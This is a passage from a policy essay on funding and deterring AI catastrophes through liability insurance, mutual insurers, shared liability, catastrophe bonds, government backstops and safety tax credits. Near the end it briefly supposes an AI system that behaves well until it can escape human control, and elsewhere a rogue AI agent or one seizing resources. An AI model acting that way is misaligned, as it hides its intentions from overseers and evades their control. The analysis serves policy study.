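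The insurer then sets a premium that must cover the average loss it expects, its expenses and profit, and a margin for uncertainty. Trout gives typical annual premiums of 0.05 to 0.5 per cent of the maximum payout for cyber insurance, and 0.3 to 3 per cent for insurance against technology companies' professional mistakes.

The insurer also sets the policy's conditions. The developer usually pays the first part of any loss, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to a limit. Exclusions remove some losses from coverage, such as those from war or radiation. The insurer can also require safeguards, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login. Small differences in wording can change what a policy covers. If it covers the acts of "users" and defines a user as an employee or contractor, it may not cover what a rogue AI agent does.

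During the year, the insurer can inspect the company or scan its systems. Weil would have insurers reassess a developer when it starts a new frontier training run, releases a model's weights or finds abilities beyond those already tested. Routine updates would stay under the existing policy.

If somebody sues the developer, the insurer typically pays for lawyers and for any damages up to the policy's limit. It can refuse if the developer broke the policy's terms. Many policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, so a developer can't count on an old policy to cover a harm discovered years later. At renewal, usually once a year, the insurer can raise the premium, demand new safeguards or decline to renew.

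### When a lower premium pays for a precaution

Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a $500 million loss. It expects to pay $10 million a year on average and adds $3 million for expenses and profit, so the premium is $13 million. The developer could halve the chance of the loss by taking a precaution that costs $4 million a year. If the insurer can confirm that the precaution works, it can cut the premium to $8 million, which leaves the developer $1 million a year better off after paying for the precaution.

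The result is different if the insurer can't tell careful clients from careless ones:

| Developer's position | Yearly saving from the precaution | Worth $4 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Uninsured and able to pay $500 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Uninsured and able to pay only $200 million | $2 million | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that ignores the precaution | Nothing | No |
| Fully insured, with a premium that reflects the precaution | $5 million | Yes |

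Insurance makes the poorer company more careful if it is priced well, but bad pricing creates moral hazard by making the richer company less careful than it would be without insurance. A deductible restores some of the incentive to be careful, but often too little. If the developer had to pay the first $100 million of a loss, the precaution would save it $1 million a year.

### What decides whether insurers reduce harm

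In the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue that government regulators generally have no better information than insurers and, unlike insurers, aren't paid according to results. Trout, an AI policy researcher, tries to work out when insurers use this advantage. In his framework, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard its cover creates. He now works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, but he finished the research before joining and AIUC did not pay for it.

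An insurer can improve on a developer's precautions only if the developer isn't already taking the right amount of care. Trout finds that frontier developers fall furthest short in guarding against large accidents that harm third parties. They race for market share, and overconfident founders tend to neglect rare disasters. Developers also spend too little on safety research because rivals share the benefits. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil says liability alone can't solve this problem. Trout sees much less for insurers to correct in small accidents that harm customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

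Insurers also have to make the effort to reduce their clients' risks. They work harder on large corporate clients than on households, because one inspection can protect a lot of money. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention.

How well insurers regulate also depends on the kind of risk. They struggle with harms that appear decades later, as asbestos injuries did, and with technologies that change faster than they can update their records. But if a single loss could ruin them, they can't wait to see how many claims arrive. The studies Trout reviews suggest that environmental insurance sometimes increased routine pollution but helped prevent large spills and leaks.

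Specialist insurers tend to prevent more losses than general insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only nuclear power, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds a surcharge for those that score badly. Competition can discourage insurers from investing in loss prevention, because an insurer that teaches a client to be safer may lose it to a cheaper rival.

A liability insurer can save money either by preventing accidents or by helping clients avoid blame. Under negligence law, courts often judge a company by what its industry normally does, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might even lose money from research that raised that standard. Trout therefore prefers strict liability for catastrophes, which leaves less to dispute in court.

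### Why Trout wants a narrow mandate

Few developers would choose to buy cover for catastrophes, so Trout thinks the government should require it. He compares two ways of doing so.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many kinds, mostly small | Specific catastrophes |
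| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Many allowed | None for the specified catastrophes |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers that the developer doesn't own outright |

Under the broad mandate, Trout expects insurers to exclude catastrophes where they can and to learn about everything else from claims. The largest developers would use captives (subsidiaries that insure only their parent company), so no independent insurer would examine those developers. The narrow mandate would put enough of an insurer's money at risk to justify studying how an AI catastrophe could happen.

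Nobody currently sells that much cover. Based on his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but he expects the market to fail well before $2 billion. His mandate would therefore need a mutual insurer, or a pool that the government made insurers join.

Even a steep premium would be small for a large developer. At a rate of 10 per cent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, less than 1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $24 billion. A one-quarter discount for good behaviour would save the company $50 million, whereas releasing a model a month early was worth $200 million in the earlier example of a company that size. The insurer would have more influence through its power to refuse cover, because the developer could not legally operate without it. That would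 make a single private insurer about as powerful as a licensing authority, and somebody would have to supervise it.

### Weil's plan to replace verifiers with insurers

Weil also wants compulsory cover, but for the losses that private insurers can afford to pay, and he would have insurers take over the work of licensed verifiers (IVOs). The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. Insurers would judge the developers, perhaps by hiring the same specialists an IVO would. They would charge more when evidence was limited, so a developer could lower its premium by letting testers see more. Weil thinks officials would need no expertise in AI, though they would surely need some to decide how much cover each developer should carry.

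One of his precedents is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the American certifier whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who needed honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, as developers would pay an IVO. Weil argues that this still works for UL because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones at risk if it catches fire. An AI system can harm strangers, who have no influence as customers over its developer.

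Pedestrians are in a similar position, and Weil's other precedent, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, does protect them. The institute, founded in 1959 and funded by American car insurers, rates cars partly on how well they avoid hitting pedestrians. Nearly every state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, so insurers pay for many pedestrian injuries and want accurate ratings.

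Fires and car crashes happen every day, so a bad safety test soon shows up in insurers' claims. But an insurer that underestimated the risk of an AI catastrophe could collect premiums for years before finding out, by which time the staff who wrote the policy might have left. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect losses too large for the insurer to pay. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

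He also expects that preventing smaller losses will give some protection against catastrophes, since preventing either requires measures such as secure test environments. That is convincing for accidents like the OpenAI breach, but less so for a model that helps somebody make a pathogen, because the insurer may have no smaller claims from which to learn what to demand.

Weil and Trout disagree about whether compulsory cover would make developers bear more of the damage they cause. Weil thinks it would, because an insurer could pay court judgments that a developer couldn't. Trout thinks this is mainly true of smaller developers. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, which would add little to the assets of the largest developers.

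### The sceptics and the example of cyber insurance

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think insurers regulate much less than histories of fire and car insurance suggest. In their view, most of what looks like regulation only limits the carelessness that insurance itself encourages. A deductible, for example, makes a driver more careful by leaving part of the cost of a crash uninsured. Making clients safer than they would have been without insurance is much harder.

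Several studies that Trout cites support Abraham and Schwarcz. Insurers that cover company directors often did little to prevent misconduct, and insurers that cover discrimination claims mostly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that American traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. But Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses, so they disagree with Trout partly about how often such insurers exist.

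Cyber insurance is the sceptics' main evidence about how insurers handle new technology. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security asked a group of experts how to expand the market, hoping that insurers would find out which safeguards worked and reward companies for using them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that this didn't happen. Insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires instead of testing clients' systems. A questionnaire can show that a company uses multi-factor authentication, but not that it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers then based premiums on the client's revenue and industry. A premium set that way would give the developer in the worked example no reason to buy its $4 million precaution.

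Cyber insurers also lacked good data, because companies kept most attacks secret and attackers kept changing their methods. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. It also reports that lawyers supplied by insurers sometimes avoided recording which safeguards were in place during an attack, in case the record helped someone sue. This protected the client in court but made it harder to learn which safeguards worked.

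Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be as bad or worse in AI. They think insurers could price the risk of driverless car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to count, but not the risk of malicious agents or rare catastrophes. They would rather have regulators require incident reports, audits and tests.

In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers have started to solve the information problem. They now scan clients' systems continuously and have agreed on some controls that every client should have. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses is cheap, whereas nobody can test a nuclear plant that way. He also argues that even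 crude premiums discourage companies from expanding too fast, because premiums rise with the scale of the business. At less than 1 per cent of revenue, though, a premium would hardly slow a race between frontier developers.

Trout agrees with the other side that cyber insurers' lawyers have sometimes concealed useful findings and that laws should force companies to disclose incidents.

### What the numbers show

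Much of the favourable evidence on cyber insurance concerns profit. Trout reports that the American cyber market's loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, was only 32.4 per cent in 2017. NotPetya, a cyberattack that cost insurers about $3 billion, happened that year. Trout takes the low ratio as a sign that insurers had priced such attacks well. But much of the NotPetya loss fell on property insurers, who had not expected to pay for cyberattacks. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under its property policies.

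The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and later recovered. By 2026 American cyber insurance was a $16.6 billion business, according to *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (Abraham and Sharkey, 2026). Insurers have evidently learned to charge enough overall, but they can do that without making any client safer.

Better evidence that insurers can change behaviour comes from underground fuel tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White reported in 2011 that the frequency of leaks fell by more than 20 per cent after Michigan closed a state clean-up fund and tank owners turned to private insurers, who charged more for risky tanks. However, the study compares well-priced cover with badly priced cover, so it doesn't show how either compares with no cover. Monitoring can also help. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let an insurer track their driving in return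 for a possible discount. They were already safer than average, and became 30 per cent safer once the tracking started.

Over longer periods, insurers' influence is hard to separate from other causes. Workplace injury rates in the United States fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states had made employers pay for injuries at work. Trout credits insurers' inspectors and engineers with much of the decline, but factories were also replacing old machinery in those years.

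Nuclear insurance is the closest precedent for a rare catastrophe. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected core damage about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000 years. Later experience was much closer to the insurers' figure. Some of this accuracy may have been caution, since premiums include a margin for uncertainty, but caution was the right response to so little data. However, the maximum coverage American Nuclear Insurers offers has barely grown since 1957, after adjusting for inflation.

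### The AI insurance market in 2026

Most American businesses have liability policies that don't mention AI and may therefore cover it by default, which insurers call silent cover. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI losses, and that by April 2026 state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose cover for a claim because the person suing it merely alleged that it used AI. At least one insurer, AIG, has said that it has no current plans to use the permission it has obtained.

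Specialist insurers sell explicit AI cover, in small amounts. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and pays if a model falls below an agreed level of accuracy. Armilla AI offers up to $25 million per customer for losses such as those caused by a model's false statements, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. Their customers are typically businesses that use AI or build products with it.

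Frontier developers need far more cover. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. Both have reportedly considered captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure. Insurers hesitate partly because thousands of businesses use the same few models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurers also can't examine models that developers restrict to selected users, such as Anthropic's Mythos.

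Abraham and Sharkey think the fears about insurability are exaggerated. They expect explicit cover to grow from a tiny base, as cyber insurance did. This view is consistent with Abraham's doubts about insurers as regulators, because insurers can pay victims reliably and still do little to prevent harm.

Some of the strongest advocates of AI insurance stand to profit from it, including Dattani and Kvist, who founded the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue that AI companies need insurance to win business customers, and so must adopt the safeguards that insurers require. Their argument is plausible where the customer is a bank that can demand proof of insurance, but it is weak for catastrophes that mostly harm people who are neither the buyer nor the seller.

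### Proposed remedies

CSIS wants NIST, the US standards agency, to run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine failures voluntarily and in confidence, as pilots do, but the law would require them to report severe ones in health care and critical infrastructure. This is the easiest of CSIS's proposals to support, because Schwarcz and Wolff also want standard incident data. Regulators could use the database even if insurers never became good at preventing harm.

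CSIS also wants state and federal officials to agree on how broad AI exclusions should be and to make insurers declare whether each kind of policy covers AI. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, began requiring similar declarations about cyberattacks in 2019. Some insurers would respond by excluding AI, but their customers would at least know before they made a claim. A third proposal is a federal backstop for the largest losses.

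*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that by 2030 insurers could offer explicit cover for AI risks with limits in the billions, but only if the industry coordinates. Insurers would need eight things, including shared incident data, safety standards, models of possible catastrophes, and better ways to monitor clients and handle claims. For the most extreme risks, the report considers separate arrangements, such as catastrophe bonds and a mutual insurer owned by developers.

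The last CSIS proposal is to license IVOs, whose findings insurers could use to set premiums. Fathom, which promotes IVOs, paid for the CSIS report. CSIS answers Weil's criticism of IVOs by pointing out that an insurer relying on a verifier's report would still have its own money at stake. That gives the insurer a reason to ignore lenient verifiers, but only for losses it would have to pay. It would help more if the insurer hired the verifier, because the verifier's client would then lose money when the report is wrong. Weil's plan already allows insurers to do this.

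## Who pays when damage exceeds what a company or insurer can cover

An AI catastrophe could cost far more than any developer or insurer can pay. For comparison, *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. The largest developers might raise a few hundred billion dollars if they sold everything, and Trout thinks no company can buy more than about $20 billion of insurance. Damages beyond what a developer can pay don't deter it, and insurers leave losses above their coverage limits out of their premiums because they won't have to pay for them.

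A developer could probably cover less of the damage than its accounts suggest. Much of its value lies in profits investors expect it to make later, and a catastrophe could wipe out those expectations within days.

### How nuclear operators share a loss

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 splits the cost of an American nuclear accident into layers. For the first layer, each plant's owner buys $500 million of private liability insurance. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

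If the damage exceeds $500 million, every operator must contribute up to $158 million for each of its large reactors, even if it had nothing to do with the accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 such reactors, so this second layer is worth $15 billion. A 5 per cent surcharge can raise each reactor's share to $165.9 million and the total, including the private insurance, to about $16.3 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would decide whether to give victims more. In 2024 Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065 (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

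Operators pay the second layer only after an accident, so they don't have to set $15 billion aside, but each has a financial stake in how the others run their plants. When utilities founded INPO, the industry's self-regulator, in 1979, the fear that another accident would close every plant was a much stronger motive than this stake. The blogger Reddy thinks the stake helped to create INPO, but it can't have mattered much, because the charge was then only $5 million per reactor.

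No accident has required money from the second layer of Price-Anderson coverage. Insurers paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, well within the first layer. But the owner of the Fukushima plant in Japan has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, roughly four times what all the layers together could provide.

### Making developers pay for one another's disasters

Friedman proposes that frontier developers share losses too, under a scheme he calls shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other developers would have to pay the rest. He models the scheme on state guaranty associations, through which surviving insurers pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

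Each developer's share of the cost would depend on its risk, which a regulator could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue. A developer could therefore save money by making itself or its rivals safer. Friedman expects developers to agree on audits and share methods for controlling their models. They now have little reason to develop such methods for others to copy.

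The proposed formula would make some careful companies subsidise careless ones, because it is based mostly on size. A large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small, reckless one. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, whose charges on banks Friedman cites as an example, also considers its examiners' ratings of each bank when setting those charges. An AI scheme would need a similar measure of risk, such as the results of independent audits.

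Sharing losses could also encourage recklessness. Friedman's main safeguard is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has paid all it can. A reckless developer would then be no better off than it is today, when its victims bear whatever it can't pay. But he worries that bankruptcy could interrupt valuable safety research or let a less scrupulous buyer acquire the developer's technology. If rivals had to pay earlier to prevent bankruptcy, he suggests treating their money as a loan to the responsible company.

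The economists Soon-Jae Lee, David Mayers and Clifford Smith reported in 1997 that shareholder-owned insurers made riskier investments after states set up guaranty associations. The associations generally based their charges on sales, so a risky insurer paid no more than a cautious one of the same size. Friedman's formula would have the same fault unless it took account of care as well as size.

Rivals would also owe nothing unless a court first held the responsible developer liable, which is hard under current negligence law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would remove part of that obstacle by making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

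### An insurer that developers own

Developers could collect some of the money before a disaster. In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), Trout, Kvist and Dattani propose a mutual insurer that would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and fund shared research. They argue that courts are slow and that most lawsuits end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, while the industry needs experts to investigate what went wrong.

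Members of the mutual would pay premiums based on their safety and the scale of their work. Trout thinks a mutual would be a better check on developers than a captive insurer because no single member would control its board. If developers refused to form one, he would have the government require them to buy cover and require insurers to provide it through a joint company. He expects this arrangement to cost more and cause more conflict than a mutual.

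Shipowners have insured one another this way since 1855. They began after a new British law exposed them to large claims that ordinary insurers didn't want to cover. Afroze (2026) reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that 12 of these mutual clubs now insure more than 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. The clubs share any claim above $10 million and together buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) that covers claims up to $3.1 billion. Agreements between the clubs raise the limit to about $9 billion. A club can charge more to shipowners who neglect safety, or refuse to cover them.

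The clubs show that competitors can insure one another for generations. But they spread losses over thousands of ships, while an AI mutual might have only five members, and the losses of any one could exhaust its funds. Afroze herself proposes AI pools for sectors such as health care and finance, which would have many more members.

A mutual insurer owned by AI developers might be able to inspect them without leaking their secrets if it employed its own inspectors and kept their reports from members. Friedman points out that large American law firms jointly own mutual insurers even though they compete fiercely. Rivals might still infer from a sudden rise in one developer's premium that it had trained a much more powerful model.

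Antitrust law would also limit what a mutual could do. The McCarran-Ferguson Act exempts much of the insurance business from federal antitrust law, but courts interpret the exemption narrowly. It would probably allow a mutual to pool loss data and set premiums, but not to coordinate how fast its members train new models. The exemption doesn't cover boycotts either, so Trout says the mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily. If the law required developers to carry insurance, a new developer would need to be able to appeal a refusal to a public authority, because its rivals would own the insurer.

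### Selling the risk to investors

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes a scheme in which investors put money into a separate company and the developer pays them a yearly return for taking the risk. If a specified AI catastrophe happens, the money goes towards the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise, they get it back when the bond ends. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

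Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 per cent a year and would demand an extra return of four to six times that loss, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 per cent of the cover each year. If five developers each spent $10 million a year, together they could buy about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. There is reason for caution, because bonds provide only about 0.5 per cent of cyber insurance cover, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the 2026 report by Trout and others.

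A developer's payments would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. If a better score lowered the rate from 14 to 10 per cent, a developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year. The developer that skipped a test in the earlier example earned more than that in a day by releasing its model early.

The hardest part is deciding what triggers payment. Basing payment on a court award would be accurate but could take years. Using a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might have little to do with the damage. Jamaica's hurricane bond, for example, paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 because the air pressure hadn't fallen far enough. An outside evaluator would also have to verify an AI event because, unlike air pressure, which anyone can check, the only records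 of what a model did may belong to its developer.

The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the industry pass a threshold. Nobody would then have to prove whose model was responsible, but each developer's conduct would have less effect on whether the bond paid. Reti and Weil suggest a two-step method that puts the money in escrow after a technical failure and releases it once a court confirms liability. This would protect the money from a developer's bankruptcy, though victims would still have to wait for the court.

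Reti and Weil think that if nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, that could mean the danger was greater than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't know enough to judge the danger. Trout and his co-authors point out that developers know far more than investors do, so somebody would still have to assess the risk before a bond could be priced.

### A $1 trillion loss, layer by layer

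These arrangements could be combined. Suppose developer A owns $300 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $1 trillion accident. It has private insurance, a catastrophe bond and cover from a mutual. Four rivals must pay whatever A can't, up to $300 billion in total. These figures are invented.

| Who pays | Amount | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| A's private insurer | $0.5 billion | $999.5 billion |
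| Investors in A's bond | $0.5 billion | $999 billion |
| The developers' mutual | $19 billion | $980 billion |
| A, until it has nothing left | $300 billion | $680 billion |
| The four rivals | $300 billion | $380 billion |
| Government and victims | $380 billion | Nothing |

Insurance and the bond cover only 2 per cent of the loss. In a disaster as costly as the pandemic, all the private layers together would cover less than 4 per cent.

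Sharing the loss still changes what the rivals want. As in the earlier example, A wouldn't buy a $500 million precaution that prevents the accident, because it would save only $300 million on average. Without shared liability, its rivals would save nothing. With it, they would save another $300 million between them:

| Rival | Share of the rivals' payment | Payment after the accident | Average saving if A takes the precaution |
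|---|---|---|---|
| B | 40% | $120 billion | $120 million |
| C | 30% | $90 billion | $90 million |
| D | 20% | $60 billion | $60 million |
| E | 10% | $30 billion | $30 million |

Spending $500 million on the precaution would now save the five developers $600 million in total. A would need another $200 million from its rivals to make the precaution worthwhile, which is more than any one of them would save. B and C could pay it together and still save money, but each would prefer the others to pay. A mutual could avoid this standoff by making the precaution a condition of cover.

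Monitoring is cheaper, so a rival might pay for it alone. If inspecting A cost $20 million, B would gain on average as long as the inspection had more than a one-in-six chance of getting A to take the precaution. E would need more than a two-in-three chance, so it would be more likely to leave the inspection to someone else.

The example assumes that A's rivals could still pay after the accident. If the disaster made investors abandon the whole industry, the rivals might not have the money, and shared liability could bankrupt developers that had done nothing wrong.

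### Paying for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes punitive damages for near misses, which would make a developer pay while it still has money. Only that developer would pay, so careful companies wouldn't subsidise it.

Under current law, American courts probably wouldn't award damages for a catastrophe that a developer only risked. They can sometimes count harm that nearly happened. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages against a company that had caused only a $19,000 loss, partly because its scheme could have cost the victim much more. But in 2007 the Court said the potential harm must be to the person suing. Hugging Face could perhaps ask for damages that reflected what OpenAI's models might have done to it, but not for the deaths of strangers in some later catastrophe.

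*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* accepts that Weil's plan needs changes to the law on negligence and punitive damages. A statute can't remove a constitutional limit, but it could create a fine for near misses, payable to the state. The state could then punish a danger to the public without treating it as an injury to one plaintiff, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

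A near miss may never reach a court because nobody was hurt badly enough to sue, or the developer settled or kept it secret. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through outside research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers. A fine large enough to reflect the catastrophe that could have happened would give developers another reason to keep near misses secret.

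Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A company could, for example, train its model to avoid small, obvious misbehaviour while leaving a more dangerous fault in place. Weil recognises this problem and would make the award larger the more catastrophes would also be prevented by the measures that prevent that kind of near miss. This is sensible, but courts would need to estimate that relationship, and nobody has the data to do it well.

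### What a government backstop encourages

Governments will probably help after a very large disaster whether or not they have promised to. Developers and insurers know this, so the expectation of help creates moral hazard even without a promise. A government that committed in advance could at least ask for something in return, and Trout and his co-authors suggest security requirements, disclosure and premiums. They add that the government could give insurers summary scores, which no private tester could produce, from classified tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks.

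Terrorism insurance shows how a government backstop can restore an insurance market. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism or charged far more for it, and some large building projects stalled because lenders required the cover. Under a law passed in 2002, insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover. After a large attack, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its relevant premiums. The government then pays 80 per cent of the remaining losses, until total losses reach $100 billion. If the industry's losses are below a set level, the government must recover some or all of its money through surcharges on later policies.

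The government charges nothing upfront for this protection. Trout and his co-authors call the programme a subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. They prefer the Price-Anderson model, under which the industry pays a large share before any public money is available. CSIS agrees and would wait for better data on AI losses before setting the amounts. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, also proposes three layers, but would use the industry's pool for smaller, recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the largest ones.

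Copying Price-Anderson's cap would be a mistake, however. Suppose the law capped liability at $20 billion for each of the five developers in the example, including the one that caused the accident. The $500 million precaution would then save A only $20 million on average, instead of $300 million. Nuclear operators have other reasons to be careful, since an accident can destroy an expensive reactor and government inspectors can close a badly run plant. Capping AI developers' liability without comparable supervision would mainly reduce the financial penalty for recklessness. A government can promise to compensate victims without capping the liability of the developer that harmed them.

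The law would also have to define the event that releases public money. Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to Merck's claim for losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. CSIS therefore wants Congress to specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the losses must be and who decides. The choice of official matters because the Treasury secretary has never certified an attack under the terrorism programme, not even the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013.

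One part of the terrorism programme would be useful for AI even without a backstop. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, the losses came to more than $240 billion. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same exercise for AI catastrophes. The exercise estimates how much a disaster would cost but not how likely it is, so insurers can't set premiums from it alone. They can use it to find losses they are covering without realising it.

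### When nobody is left to pay or collect

No payment can deter a catastrophe that would stop courts and companies from functioning. A reader raised this objection to Reti and Weil's bonds, writing that the disasters people fear most will leave "no courts, no measurement, no industry". Insurance has the same limit, because an insurer has no reason to charge for a disaster that would destroy both it and everyone who could make a claim.

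Near-miss damages avoid this problem only if there are near misses. Weil notes in Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* that an AI system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, giving no warning. He has argued in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance, but he also concedes that it probably can't deter catastrophes that are unlikely to produce near misses.

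A government could charge developers a yearly fee for the risk of such a catastrophe, since a fee doesn't depend on anyone making a claim later. But it would have to estimate the risk. Friedman cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 5 per cent chance of AI causing an extinction-level event, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25 per cent or more. The fee could be several times too high or too low, depending on which estimate the government used.

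Rules that apply before harm occurs don't need such a precise estimate. A regulator can require secure test environments, or use an emergency order to stop a model, if it has good reason to think the danger is serious. It can also fine a developer for breaking those rules while the developer still exists and can pay.

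## Tax credits, public contracts and other rewards for safety

Developers have a reason to fight fines and compulsory insurance, which cost them money. Rewards meet less resistance. In *Catalytic Regulation*, the law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) points out that a tax credit imposes no compliance costs, slows nobody down and doesn't require a senator to argue for restricting American companies while they compete with China.

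Rewards can also encourage developers to invent new safety precautions. A regulator can fine companies for skipping a known precaution, but it can't sensibly fine them for failing to invent a new one. The market doesn't pay enough for such inventions either, because a developer that publishes a reliable way to catch models deceiving their users bears the whole cost, while its rivals can copy the method for free.

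Arbel cites Volvo as a company that benefited from sharing safety technology. Volvo let rivals use its three-point seat belt from 1959 and built a reputation for safety. But car buyers can see a seat belt and are protected by it themselves. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be the developer's customers, so the developer is less likely to recoup its safety spending through its reputation.

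### A tax credit for safety research

*AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a 25 per cent tax credit for research in eight areas, including security, alignment and ways of interpreting models. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive details removed) and maintain a public safety framework. The credit would expire after ten years.

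Suppose a developer spent $80 million on this research last year and would spend $100 million this year without any credit. The credit persuades it to spend $120 million. What the public gets for its money depends on which spending the credit covers:

| The 25 per cent credit covers | Public cost | Part paid for work that would have happened anyway | Public cost per extra dollar of research |
|---|---|---|---|
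| All $120 million | $30 million | $25 million | $1.50 |
| Only spending above last year's $80 million | $10 million | $5 million | $0.50 |

The group's version appears to be the expensive one. In its example, Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* applies the 25 per cent rate to all of a fictional developer's $40 million of research. A developer only has to spend more than it did last year to qualify, so one that spent $80 million last year would get nothing for spending $80 million again, but about $20 million for spending one dollar more.

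A tax credit that covers only the increase in research spending is cheaper, but it gives a weaker incentive if the baseline moves every year. With a 25 percent credit, an extra dollar of research earns the company 25 cents now but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which cuts next year's credit by 25 cents. The company gains little more than the use of the money for a year. Fixing the baseline for several years would largely avoid this problem.

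Haykel also suggests exempting some income from tax, which would be a much weaker reward. Exempting $10 million of income saves a company $2.1 million at the federal corporate rate of 21 per cent, about 5 per cent of the $40 million it spent. A developer with no taxable profit would gain nothing, so Haykel raises the possibility of paying the credit in cash or letting companies sell it.

Developers can already claim a general research credit for work that makes models more capable. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports OpenAI's request that the credit also cover computing capacity it reserves in other companies' data centres. A safety credit would therefore have to add to the general one, as Americans for Responsible Innovation intends. If companies had to choose between the two, the safety credit would do much less to favour safety research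 over capability research.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, in *Racing to Safety*, estimate that developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. They propose combining a research credit with incentives for customers, and taking tax benefits back from unsafe developers. But the threat of losing $30 million in tax benefits would not deter the early release worth $200 million in the earlier example.

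### What happened with drugs for rare diseases

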